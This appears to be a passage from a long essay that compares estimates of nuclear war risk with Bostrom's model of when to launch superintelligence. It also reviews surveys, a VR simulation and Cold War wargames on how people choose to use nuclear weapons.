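In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) studied a different route to nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires back. They had more data for the early steps. Between 1977 and 1983, American officers held between 43 and 255 conferences a year about possible signs of a missile launch. In some years two alarms led to a more serious conference, and in others none did.

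They knew of no false alarm that had led to the next two steps, a full attack conference with the president and an order to launch. To estimate the probabilities of these steps, they used a standard statistical rule that starts by treating every probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, then lowers the estimate after each harmless alarm. After *n* harmless alarms the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2), so after ten there would still be an estimated chance of about 8 per cent that the next one leads to disaster.

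In 10,000 simulations, their median estimate was 0.9 per cent a year and their mean was 2 per cent, with 90 per cent of results between 0.02 and 7 per cent. If leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3 per cent. The statistical rule probably raises these figures, because a handful of harmless alarms cannot rule out high values. Barrett and colleagues accept that some of their inputs are probably too high, though they also left out many ways the system could fail. They trust the ranges and general trends more than any single figure.

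The two governments could remove about two-thirds of this danger by keeping their missile submarines far from each other's coasts. Leaders would then have longer to check a warning, and the median would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent.

Baum and colleagues later extended the method to 14 routes to war and collected 60 historical incidents, but declined to calculate a probability because they would have had to judge how close each incident came to war, which experts dispute. Counting incidents gives good figures for the early steps towards war, but the probability of war depends just as much on the last steps, for which there are no incidents to count.

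Hellman came to prefer a simpler method. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), he argues that an estimate of 10 per cent a year is too high, since the world would then have had less than one chance in 500 of surviving sixty years. He thinks 0.1 per cent is too low, since it would mean that present policies could continue for about a thousand years before a full-scale war. That leaves about 1 per cent, with a range from 0.3 to 3 per cent. He uses the world's survival as evidence against high values, but he rejects low ones mostly because he finds them hard to believe, as did most of the roughly 1,000 people he asked.

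Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the nuclear danger to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years before Russia's invasion of Ukraine and once a year during the war. With one bullet in six chambers, that is a risk of about 1 per cent a year before the invasion and 17 per cent a year during the war. Even at 17 per cent, the world would have nearly an even chance of getting through four such years, so a few years of survival hardly test his claim.

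### Asking forecasters

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. Spread evenly over 21 years, these probabilities are about 0.24 and 0.05 per cent a year.

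| Estimate | What it covers | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war through a Cuban crisis | 0.02–0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US–Russian war through a false alarm | Median 0.9%, range 0.02–7% |
| Hellman, 2020 | Full-scale war by any route | About 1%, range 0.3–3% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | At least 10 million deaths | About 0.24% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths | About 0.05% |

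Hellman's 1 per cent is twenty times the superforecasters' figure. The disagreement is wider than that ratio, because the superforecasters' lower figure also covers wars that kill 10 million people without being full-scale. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions settled within months or a few years, and nobody knows how well that skill carries over to events that have never happened. Experts know more about the weapons, but may have chosen the subject because it already worried them.

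### What eighty years without nuclear war can rule out

If the chance of war is *p* each year, the chance of eighty years without one is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰.

| Chance of war per year | Chance of 80 years without war |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 3% | 9% |
| 5% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

Statisticians often reject a hypothesis under which what happened had less than a 5 per cent chance. By that standard, eighty years of survival rule out a steady risk above about 3.7 per cent a year. They do not rule out any lower risk, and they only weakly favour 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent. Someone who began by thinking those two values equally likely should now give 0.1 per cent about a two-thirds chance. The survivorship effect described with the close calls slightly weakens even this evidence.

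The risk has also varied over time. If the Cuban crisis carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war and every other year a chance of 0.1 per cent, the world would still have had about a 62 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war until now. The absence of such a war is therefore compatible with Kennedy's lower figure. If he was right, future danger depends more on how often such crises recur than on the risk in an ordinary year.

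### From war to existential catastrophe

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and about 1 in 10 from misaligned AI. He warned that each figure could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction. He arrived at them through considered judgement and did not calculate them from a model.

Ord's nuclear figure is low mainly because he thinks humanity would probably survive even a full-scale war. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years, and billions might starve. But he expects people to survive in places such as New Zealand, which is far from likely targets and has a mild ocean climate. Ord's figure implies that about one war in 600 would be existential if the chance of war is 1 per cent a year, or about one in 200 if it is the experts' 0.24 per cent.

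In a 2022 forecasting tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, 169 people also gave separate forecasts for nuclear catastrophe and extinction. The median superforecaster gave a 4 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and about a 0.07 per cent chance that they would cause extinction. Nuclear experts gave about 8 and 0.55 per cent. Dividing the extinction medians by the catastrophe medians is rough, but it suggests that between 2 and 7 per cent of nuclear wars that killed more than a tenth of humanity would end in extinction. The share of all nuclear wars would be smaller.

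In the same tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at about 0.4 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Ord and the forecasters disagree greatly about the size of the dangers, but they all rate AI as more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction.

### Bostrom's condition for launching

Bostrom compares how long people now alive can expect to live with and without superintelligence. His simplest model has five quantities:

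- *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once.
- *m*₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence.
- *m*₁ is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch.
- *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after a successful launch.

Someone with a constant yearly chance *m* of dying lives another 1/*m* years on average. Without superintelligence, that person can expect *q*₀/*m*₀ years, adjusted for quality. Launching it gives a chance of 1 − *x* of getting *q*₁/*m*₁. The launch raises the expected total if (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁ is greater than *q*₀/*m*₀, which is the same as

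*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

The average living person has about 40 years left, so *m*₀ is 1/40. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing and leave everyone with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year. That gives an average of 1,400 more years, so *m*₁ is 1/1,400. If the quality of life stays the same, *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. Even a 96 per cent chance of immediate death would meet this condition, since 4 per cent of 1,400 years is 56 years, which is more than 40.

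The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on whether superintelligence would cure ageing. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if it also doubled the quality of life.

Even an extra 1 per cent yearly chance of dying in a nuclear war would raise Bostrom's limit only from 97 to 98 per cent. The argument from human failure needs a version of the model in which AI ends nuclear war but does not affect ageing. If the chance of war is 1 per cent a year and a war kills one person in three, the highest acceptable risk from AI is about 12 per cent. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.05 per cent a year, it is below 1 per cent. Most of the risk that Bostrom's condition allows therefore depends on the benefit of longer lives.

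The condition counts only people now alive because Bostrom adopts a person-affecting perspective. An impersonal perspective would also count everyone who might be born later. Bostrom showed in a 2003 paper that, from an impersonal perspective, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely.

### Launching now or later

The figure of 97 per cent applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make AI safer. If the risk falls at a continuous rate *r* a year, people now alive should launch once it has dropped to

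(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

If *r* is 10 per cent a year, the limit is about 19 per cent, far below 97 per cent. Waiting is worth more when safety research is faster, so the limit falls to about 5 per cent if *r* is 50 per cent and rises to about 69 per cent if *r* is 1 per cent. Someone who starts with a 50 per cent risk and expects it to fall by a twentieth each year would wait about nine years, then launch with the risk still at 32 per cent.

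Bostrom also finds that caring less about the distant future usually favours waiting, because most of the extra centuries of life then count for little. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the limit falls from 19 per cent to about 16. The prospect of a much better life after the launch favours launching sooner, as does giving priority to the worst off, since old and sick people cannot wait long.

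He expects safety research to go fastest once developers can directly study a system capable of superintelligence, so a pause at that stage would gain more than an earlier one. In many of his scenarios the best length is between a few months and a few years. His slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version of his model, developers test the system during the pause, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk. A single pass is then weak evidence of safety, because a system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone would pass four tests in five.

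### Binder's timing rule

A rule that Binder derived in 2021, which Bostrom cites, leaves out lifespans and asks how to give humanity the best chance of survival. Let *h* be the yearly hazard of extinction from everything except AI, and *P* the chance that a superintelligence launched today would cause extinction. Safety research lowers *P* at a rate *s*. After *t* years of waiting, the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is

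*e*^(−*ht*) × (1 − *P*)

Waiting a little longer has a cost and a benefit. The cost is the background hazard, which reduces the chance of survival at the rate *h*. The benefit is that *P* falls at the rate *sP*, which increases the chance of a safe launch, 1 − *P*, by a proportion *sP*/(1 − *P*). People should go on waiting while the benefit is greater than the cost. The best moment to launch comes when the two are equal, so that

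*P*/(1 − *P*) = *h*/*s*

For example, let *P* start at 10 per cent and *s* be 10 per cent a year. With a hazard of 1 per cent, *h*/*s* is 0.1, and *P* must fall to 9.1 per cent, which takes about one year.

Hellman's 1 per cent is an estimate of the chance of full-scale nuclear war, but the rule needs the chance of extinction or something equally final. If 5 per cent of such wars would be existential catastrophes, *h* is 0.05 per cent and *h*/*s* is 0.005. *P* must then fall to about 0.5 per cent, which takes about thirty years. Treating every such war as the end of humanity shortens the best wait from thirty years to one.

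| Existential hazard per year | Survival if launched now | After 1 year | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| 0.05% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 98.0% |

At the higher hazard, waiting a year brings almost no benefit and waiting thirty years is very harmful. Launching now is the serious mistake at the lower hazard, because it reduces the chance of survival by eight percentage points.

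The answer also depends on *P* and *s*, which nobody has measured. With the lower hazard, someone who starts from the AI experts' 3 per cent should wait about 18 years, and someone who starts from the superforecasters' 0.4 per cent should not wait at all. Both percentages are for extinction by 2100, though, so they already allow for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence by then. If safety research makes no progress, waiting gains nothing, however high *P* is.

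Ord puts the risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 over a century, or 0.001 per cent a year. If nuclear war were the only danger besides AI and *P* were 10 per cent, the best wait would be about 69 years. His figures for all dangers except AI, mainly engineered pandemics and dangers not yet foreseen, come to about 9 per cent over the century, which shortens the best wait to about 24 years. On Ord's numbers, a case for building AI soon would have to rely much more on pandemics and unknown dangers than on nuclear weapons.

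Binder's rule also leaves out most nuclear wars, because it counts only the few from which humanity would never recover. If the risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, waiting thirty years brings a 26 per cent chance of one. Yet a war that killed two billion people would usually count for nothing under the rule. Even someone who cares mostly about the distant future might want to count such a war, because the survivors could build AI with less care than people would today.

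### Hazards that remain after AI

So far *h* has stood for all the danger other than AI, as if a successful superintelligence would remove it completely. Some of that danger might remain, because governments could keep their nuclear weapons or use AI to design worse ones.

Call the hazard before the launch *h*₀ and the hazard after a successful launch *h*₁. The chance of surviving to some distant year *T* is then

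*e*^(−*h*₀*t*) × (1 − *P*) × *e*^(−*h*₁(*T* − *t*))

which equals

*e*^(−*h*₁*T*) × *e*^(−(*h*₀ − *h*₁)*t*) × (1 − *P*)

The launch date does not affect the first factor. The rest is the same as in Binder's model, with *h*₀ − *h*₁ in place of *h*. The rule becomes

*P*/(1 − *P*) = (*h*₀ − *h*₁)/*s*

Waiting adds only the danger that AI would have removed. If AI halved a hazard of 0.05 per cent, the best wait in the example would grow from 30 years to about 37. If it removed only a tenth of the hazard, the best wait would be about 53 years. If AI left the world more dangerous each year than before, launching it would never improve humanity's chance of survival.

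Bostrom makes the same subtraction, *m*₀ − *m*₁, but it barely changes his result because he assumes that superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths. The subtraction matters far more to the argument from human failure, because AI might do little about nuclear war if leaders ignored its advice, and the whole of *h*₀ would then remain.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) recommends measures that would help whichever figures are right, including working on AI safety and governance and reducing all other existential risks. Reducing nuclear risk fits well with Binder's rule, because it saves lives if people build AI soon and makes waiting less dangerous if they do not.

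### Who is running the risk

Binder's rule can also be written as a limit. It is best to launch once *P* has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *s*). This limit is almost identical to Bostrom's, but it uses the yearly chance of extinction instead of a person's yearly chance of dying. The two models therefore differ mainly in whose survival matters.

| Whose survival counts | Yearly hazard | Highest acceptable AI risk | Wait if the risk starts at 10% |
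|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity | 0.05% | 0.5% | About 30 years |
| A government that nuclear war would destroy | 1% | 9% | About 1 year |
| A person with 40 years left, if AI cures ageing | 2.5% | 19% | None |

All three rows assume that the risk from AI falls by 10 per cent a year. The people who would decide are presidents and company directors, most of whom are not young. If they put themselves or their own countries first, they would accept far more risk than is best for humanity's survival.

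### Objections to Bostrom's paper, and his replies

Häggström accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that superintelligence is like surgery for a fatal disease, and the modest one is that the comparison holds if only existing people count. Häggström fears that policymakers will remember only the bold claim.

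The paper says that its analysis does not by itself support any policy. In reply to critics, Bostrom has added that he treats the person-affecting perspective as one part of a mixed moral view, not the whole truth, and that his earlier papers explored the impersonal perspective in the same way. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but a weaker defence of the surgery comparison, which he states without that qualification in the first line of the paper.

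Other critics accept that only existing people count but say the model misrepresents what those people want. Many people want humanity to continue after their own deaths. Bostrom does consider concern for family, and thinks love for grandchildren, which favours waiting, roughly cancels out love for grandparents, which favours haste. But this covers only relatives who are already alive. He told critics that voters and governments give little weight to people not yet conceived. The critics replied that governments plan decades ahead for the climate, and much further for nuclear waste.

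If the model also assumed that each person valued humanity's survival as much as 40 extra years of their own life, the highest acceptable risk for a now-or-never launch would fall only from 97 to 94 per cent. If they valued it as much as 1,000 extra years, it would fall to 57 per cent. In this simple model, a mild wish for humanity to continue therefore changes little, and only a very strong one would rule out most of the gambles that Häggström finds appalling.

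A third objection starts from Bostrom's footnote saying that *x* could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the model treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would call the certain killing monstrous, but the gamble is arguably worse because it would probably leave no survivors.

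Bostrom replies that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not whether the risk is acceptable. The model ignores fairness and the possibility that extra years are worth less to someone who already has many. He also suggests that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected numbers match. Given these replies, he need not endorse the bargain, but the 97 per cent figure also can't be used as a level of risk that society ought to accept.

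The risk from AI falls over time while the limit stays the same, so the model does not block a launch forever, as one critic thought it would. The critic's worry was that people who consulted the model a year into a three-year wait, with the same life expectancy, would be given three years again. Politics does create a real danger of endless delay. Bostrom notes that if the people in charge are always healthy and fairly young, each new group may have its own reasons to put off the launch.

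The worst outcome in Bostrom's model is death, but some critics fear that a few powerful people might use an obedient superintelligence to keep everyone else in servitude, and use advanced medicine to prolong it for centuries. If such a life were as bad as a successful outcome would be good, each percentage point of its probability would cancel out a percentage point of the probability of success. Bostrom has not added a term for this outcome to his formula.

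Critics also ask why Bostrom treats superintelligence as the main hope of ending ageing when medical research alone might do it. He agrees that a medical solution would change the answer. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait fifty years for safer AI. But he thinks longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far, and hopes that AI less powerful than superintelligence might speed it up.

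All these models assume that a single patient, well-informed decision-maker can set the launch date. According to the argument from human failure, the world has no such decision-maker. Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could go wrong. Some countries might cheat or move their work into secret military projects. Computing power could build up during the pause and make progress dangerously fast afterwards, or a temporary ban could become permanent. He also says that safety tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

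## Experiments on how people choose about nuclear weapons

Researchers have studied how people choose about nuclear weapons using surveys, a virtual-reality simulation and the records of wargames, in which players act as decision-makers in an imagined crisis. The results vary widely. Officials in Cold War games rarely used nuclear weapons. In surveys, from a seventh to more than half of Americans chose a nuclear strike, depending on the question. In the simulation, most volunteers fired back at an apparent attack.

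### A choice like Truman's

The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons* reports that American approval of Truman's decision to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell from 85 per cent just after the war to 45 per cent by 2015. A moral rule against nuclear weapons may have taken hold, or Americans may have found the bombing easier to condemn because the war was over and their soldiers no longer faced invading Japan.

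In an experiment reported in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) put Americans in a position like Truman's. In an imagined war with Iran, the United States could win on the ground but lose 20,000 soldiers, or it could destroy an Iranian city with a nuclear weapon to shock the government into surrender. Some participants read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and others read that it would kill 2 million.

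Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that about 56 per cent preferred the strike when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48 per cent when it would kill 2 million. At either death toll, about 59 per cent said they would support a president who ordered it. Some people who would not have chosen the strike were therefore willing to back a leader who did. According to The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan told an audience at Harvard that he found it politically very significant that support "didn't drop off" even at 2 million deaths.

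### Varying the number of deaths

Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, changed the numbers in the same scenario. In autumn 2024 they ran fourteen online surveys with 2,957 American adults, about half Republicans and half Democrats, and paid each a small fee. Each person read a mock news story in which Iran sinks an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 sailors, and the United States invades. The president's advisers then describe a nuclear strike on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city.

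The surveys differed in how many American soldiers would die if the ground war continued. In six of them, people were told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and in six others, 2 million. In all twelve, they were told that no more soldiers would die if the strike went ahead. The table shows how many people preferred the strike, using counts from the study's supplement.

| American deaths if the ground war continues | Prefer a strike killing 100,000 | Prefer a strike killing 2 million |
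|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 21% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 25% |
| 8,000 | 36% | 32% |
| 20,000 | 46% | 36% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 36% |

Overall, about 70 per cent of choices were for the ground war. When that war was expected to kill 20,000 Americans, support for a strike was 10 to 12 percentage points lower than Sagan and Valentino had found, though the two samples came from different years and survey companies. But more than a fifth of people would have killed at least 100,000 civilians to save 100 soldiers in a war that the United States was going to win anyway.

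The scenario omits how many Iranians would die in the ground war, which a real president would want to know. The number could be very large if the army had to fight its way into Tehran. A respondent who assumed a very high toll might have thought that the smaller strike would save Iranian lives too.

### Psychic numbing

When few American lives were at stake, a twentyfold increase in civilian deaths barely changed support for the strike. Slovic and colleagues explain this by psychic numbing, in which people's feelings weaken as the number of victims grows. As an illustration, if the feeling of loss grew with the square root of the number of deaths, two million deaths would feel only about 4.5 times as bad as 100,000.

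The same idea predicts that saving a given number of lives will matter less to people when more are in danger. Under the square-root rule, cutting American deaths from 8,000 to zero removes about 89 units of felt loss, while cutting them from 20,000 to 12,000 removes about 32. The remaining two surveys tested this prediction by offering a strike that would cut American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000. Support for this strike was lower than for one that cut deaths from 8,000 to zero, and the researchers estimated a 98 per cent probability that the difference was real.

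That result is consistent with numbing, but it has other possible explanations. People may care especially about reaching zero, as the researchers note, or they may doubt the value of a strike after which 12,000 more Americans die.

The flat response to civilian deaths is also ambiguous. Someone who would destroy a city to save 100 soldiers probably gives Iranian lives little weight at any number, and someone who rejects all nuclear use will ignore the number too. A population of these two kinds of people would produce the same flat pattern, even if nobody's feelings were numb. When more American soldiers were at risk, the number of civilian deaths did affect people's answers. With 40,000 soldiers at risk, half of respondents accepted 100,000 civilian deaths, but only 36 per cent accepted 2 million. Several said they had compared the two death tolls, and one described 100,000 foreigners for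 40,000 Americans as "ok".

### Adding a second bomb

Later in each survey, the researchers offered both strikes alongside the ground war and asked people to choose again. Of those who had first seen only the larger strike, 27.6 per cent had wanted it. With the smaller one also available, 40 per cent wanted one strike or the other. One person who switched from the ground war to the smaller strike, which would kill 100,000 civilians, wrote that it was "kind of like a bargain". The 169 people who made that switch accounted for most of the increase.

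Scientific American likens this to the decoy effect, in which a cinema's poor-value medium popcorn makes the large one look like a good deal. Slovic and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not fit these 169 people, because the new option was better than the old one. A person can consistently refuse to kill 2 million people to save 20,000 soldiers but agree to kill 100,000 to save them.

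The popcorn comparison does fit the people who saw the smaller strike first and were then also offered the larger one. Adding a worse alternative should not have made the smaller strike more attractive, and on the whole it did not. Total support for a strike rose only from 31.6 to 32.2 per cent.

Comparing the two groups gives better evidence of inconsistency, because the order in which people learned of their options changed what they chose. People were randomly assigned which strike they saw first, and by the end everyone was choosing from the same three options. Yet 40 per cent of one group and 32 per cent of the other wanted a strike, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

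The danger of adding a smaller strike to the list depends on which outcome one fears. Multiplying each strike's death toll by the share of people who chose it gives the average civilian deaths per decision. Adding the smaller strike lowered that average from about 550,000 to 140,000, because most of those who had wanted the larger one switched. Someone who thinks that any nuclear use could lead to a much bigger war will worry more about the additional people who chose a nuclear strike. Adding the larger strike drew 45 people away from the smaller one and raised the average from about 32,000 deaths to 108,000.

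### Who chose the strike

Slovic and colleagues also asked about eight attitudes they consider punitive, including support for the death penalty, belief in hell and the view that some people deserve to suffer. Among people who held at least five of them, 47 per cent preferred the smaller strike, compared with about 10 per cent of those who held one or none. For the larger strike, the figures were 43 and 8 per cent.

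Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to choose a strike, but the difference nearly disappeared among people with similar punitive scores. The researchers conclude that the party gap is mostly psychological. Their questions make this hard to establish, because the eight attitudes in the score include opposition to gun control and to removing Confederate monuments, on which the parties already disagree. The score may therefore partly measure party loyalty. Also, only 26 Republicans in the main surveys had low scores.

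About 36 per cent of women and 28 per cent of men chose the smaller strike, although more women than men said their preference was slight. In the surveys that did not mention American deaths, men were more willing than women to use nuclear weapons. The researchers infer that women cared more than men about protecting the soldiers.

For the argument from human failure, the range between individuals matters more than the average, because a leader with sole authority over nuclear weapons could come from either end of that range.

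### President for a few minutes

Survey respondents had unlimited time and were not under attack. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg designed *The Nuclear Biscuit* to recreate the hardest version of the decision. A participant puts on a headset, takes the oath as president, and soon learns of an incoming nuclear strike. Advisers then present three ways to retaliate before the country's land-based missiles are destroyed. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security says the pair collected data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021.

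Most participants launched, but reports differ on how many. One reported figure is about 90 per cent of 79 participants. Riles, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, an introduction to an interview with Weiner, gives two-thirds. ISPR's *’15 minutes to save the world’*, which reproduces a 2021 newspaper report, quotes Kütt as saying that most people chose to escalate and "only very few decided not to respond", which is closer to the higher figure. Chance alone would not explain a gap this large among 79 people, so the two figures may refer to different groups of participants or different ways of counting. Weiner and Kütt (2025) have deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews in a research archive as *Nuclear Biscuit*, so others should be able to do their own count.

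In a seminar abstract published by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt say their results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally in such a crisis. According to Riles, Weiner found that people fell back on habits and phrases they had learned, and tried harder to protect the missiles than human lives. Participants also launched after hearing that the warning might be false.

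But the simulation cannot show how often people get the decision wrong, because it ends when a military aide displays the launch codes and nobody finds out whether the attack was real. If it was, some supporters of nuclear deterrence would say that a president who fired back had done the right thing.

The list of options may also have raised the number of launches. Participants could choose not to retaliate, but all three plans on the list were for retaliation. Weiner has since tested this in a separate survey experiment, described in Scientific American. When the list included an explicit option not to launch, more people held back, including some who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner concludes that these people had wanted to hold back but did not think to reject the whole list.

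### Officials in Cold War games

During the Cold War, American officials played many war games that simulated nuclear crises. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Reid Pauly (2018) studied 26 of these games, played from 1958 to 1972, whose records are now declassified. The players were military officers, diplomats and civilian officials, some of them very senior. They worked in teams, usually over several days. Each team discussed the crisis and wrote down its moves, and the group running the game then decided what happened next.

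The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against countries that had none. Pauly found that they often cited fear of retaliation and the practical objection that nuclear weapons were badly suited to the job, for example because there were few good targets. They also worried about America's reputation if it used the bomb. They argued less often that using it would be morally wrong.

These games are the closest thing to evidence about how experienced people would handle a slow crisis, but they have weaknesses. Nobody can die in a game, and officials who play in front of colleagues may want to look responsible. The organisers usually wanted to explore a crisis, and a nuclear war would have cut it short. Written records may also leave out moral objections, because officials might find it easier to tell a room full of generals that a strike would not work than that it would be wrong.

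### Why the results differ

| Study | Who chose | What they were deciding | Setting | Chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagan and Valentino | American public | First use against Iran | Survey | 48–56% |
| Slovic and colleagues | Paid online volunteers | First use against Iran | Survey | 14–50% |
| *The Nuclear Biscuit* | Students and policy professionals | Retaliation for an apparent attack | Alone, with minutes to decide | Two-thirds to about 90% |
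| Pauly | American officials | Whether to escalate a crisis | Team discussion over days | Rarely |

There is some evidence that officials' greater knowledge and caution may not fully explain why they chose differently from the public. In late 2024 researchers asked 103 British members of parliament and more than 800 American and British government employees to imagine advising their leader after Iran had killed thousands of people with chemical weapons. Some read that the public strongly opposed a nuclear response, and others that the public strongly supported it. With public support, the share likely to advise a nuclear strike rose from 34 to 57 per cent among the American employees, and from 19 to 35 per cent among the members of parliament. These figures are much closer to the public's answers than to the behaviour of the officials in Pauly's games.

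Few of these government employees were as senior as the Cold War players, and the scenarios were different. Still, the results suggest that the setting matters as well as the person. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (2023), which studied nuclear weapons with limited effects, compared survey answers directly with play in a wargame and found a weaker tendency towards escalation in the game. A survey can state that a strike will end the war, but players in a game have to imagine how an opponent will respond, and that opponent may be a real person.

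People also find it easier to justify retaliation than first use. The officials surveyed in 2024 were more willing to recommend nuclear weapons after an imagined North Korean nuclear attack than after the Iranian chemical one, and public opinion affected their advice less in the North Korean case. This greater willingness to retaliate may explain some of the launches in *The Nuclear Biscuit*, and time pressure may explain others. But participants faced a reported nuclear attack, a countdown and a list of retaliatory plans at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

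### A taboo or a high price

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald has argued that a nuclear taboo helps explain why no country has used the bomb since 1945. Such a taboo is a moral norm that makes leaders treat nuclear use as unthinkable, not just unwise. A leader under a taboo would not weigh how many soldiers a strike might save.

Many Americans see serious objections to using nuclear weapons but think a large enough benefit can outweigh them. Stanford News (2017) reports that Sagan and Valentino found little support for the nuclear taboo. The later surveys agree, since support for a strike grew steadily as more American lives were at stake. About one person in seven chose a strike even when no American deaths were mentioned. When the smaller strike was the alternative, the share who strongly preferred the ground war fell from 49 per cent at 100 American deaths to 18 per cent at 40,000.

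Others behave much as the theory predicts. About 60 per cent of respondents in the main surveys chose the ground war both times. More than four-fifths of them said the principle that nuclear weapons should never be used was important to their choice. Almost a third of those who chose the smaller strike both times said the same, so people who agree with the principle sometimes break it.

The scenario also removes most practical reasons for restraint, because Iran has no nuclear weapons and the strike is certain to work. Support fell when researchers put such reasons back. *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support*, a summary by the anti-war group World BEYOND War, describes two survey experiments in which vivid information about the victims made people less willing to use nuclear weapons. An explicit risk of retaliation had the same effect.

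The Cold War games support the theory in a different way, because officials who feared for their country's reputation expected other people to be appalled by nuclear use. A norm can therefore restrain a leader who does not personally share it, as long as voters and allies do. But if the public wants a strike, the same pressure can push leaders towards one, as the 2024 survey of officials shows. The evidence rules out a taboo so strong that most people will not consider nuclear use at all, but it is consistent with a weaker norm that many people hold and that officials have to take into account.

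### Which people to measure against

An AI system that chose to use nuclear weapons in 30 per cent of simulated crises would look typical beside the survey respondents, restrained beside the volunteers in *The Nuclear Biscuit* and reckless beside the Cold War officials. Researchers who compare language models with expert players in wargames have to choose one of these standards, and their choice could determine whether the models or the experts appear to do better.

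A fair comparison would also give both sides the same list of options. The comparison is meant to help decide who should control real weapons, so the most relevant human standard is the procedure a government actually uses. In a false alarm, a US president would have a few minutes and a prepared list of strikes. Nobody has tested this procedure with real presidents. For first use in a war like the imaginary one with Iran, a president would have days to consult others, though no law requires consultation.

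These studies record how often people choose to use nuclear weapons, but they don't measure accuracy either. Whether a choice was a mistake depends on disputed moral and strategic beliefs. Consistency is easier to measure. If people choose differently because they saw the same options in a different order, something is wrong with the decision whatever the right answer is. Researchers could give an AI system the same test.

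### Better procedures

The list of options given to a president is the easiest thing to change. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, want "do not launch", "pause and verify" and non-nuclear responses to appear on the same page as the strikes and in the same format. Weiner's survey experiment supports this directly. A president could still choose to strike, but would not have to think of waiting unprompted. The experiments with two strikes also suggest leaving the most destructive plans off the page unless there is a strong reason to include them.

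Requiring a president to consult others would be a larger change. Georgetown Journal of International Affairs quotes Donald Trump's answer when an interviewer asked whether anything could constrain his power in the world: "My own morality. My own mind." Daniel Post, a co-author of the fourteen surveys and a former adviser on nuclear strikes at Strategic Command, told NTI's *Risky Business* that sole authority has little benefit when a decision is not urgent, and that the rules could at least require a president to consult the cabinet and military advisers before using nuclear weapons first. Slovic and colleagues would also give somebody the job of arguing against a strike.

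Six in ten Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs. But the experiments give only indirect evidence that consultation helps. The officials in Pauly's games held back from using nuclear weapons after group discussion, though they also had more time and experience than the people in the other studies. Advisers can share a president's anger or tell a president what the public wants to hear. To find out how much consultation helps, researchers would have to give the same crisis to individuals and to groups, with equal time to decide.

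Consultation can do little when warheads are minutes away, so the remedy for a false alarm is more time. Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR* describes how the group, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, showed the simulation to officials in 2020. The group wants governments to end launch on warning and take missiles off high alert. The experiments have not tested these changes either, though the model of false alarms by Barrett and colleagues suggests they would help.

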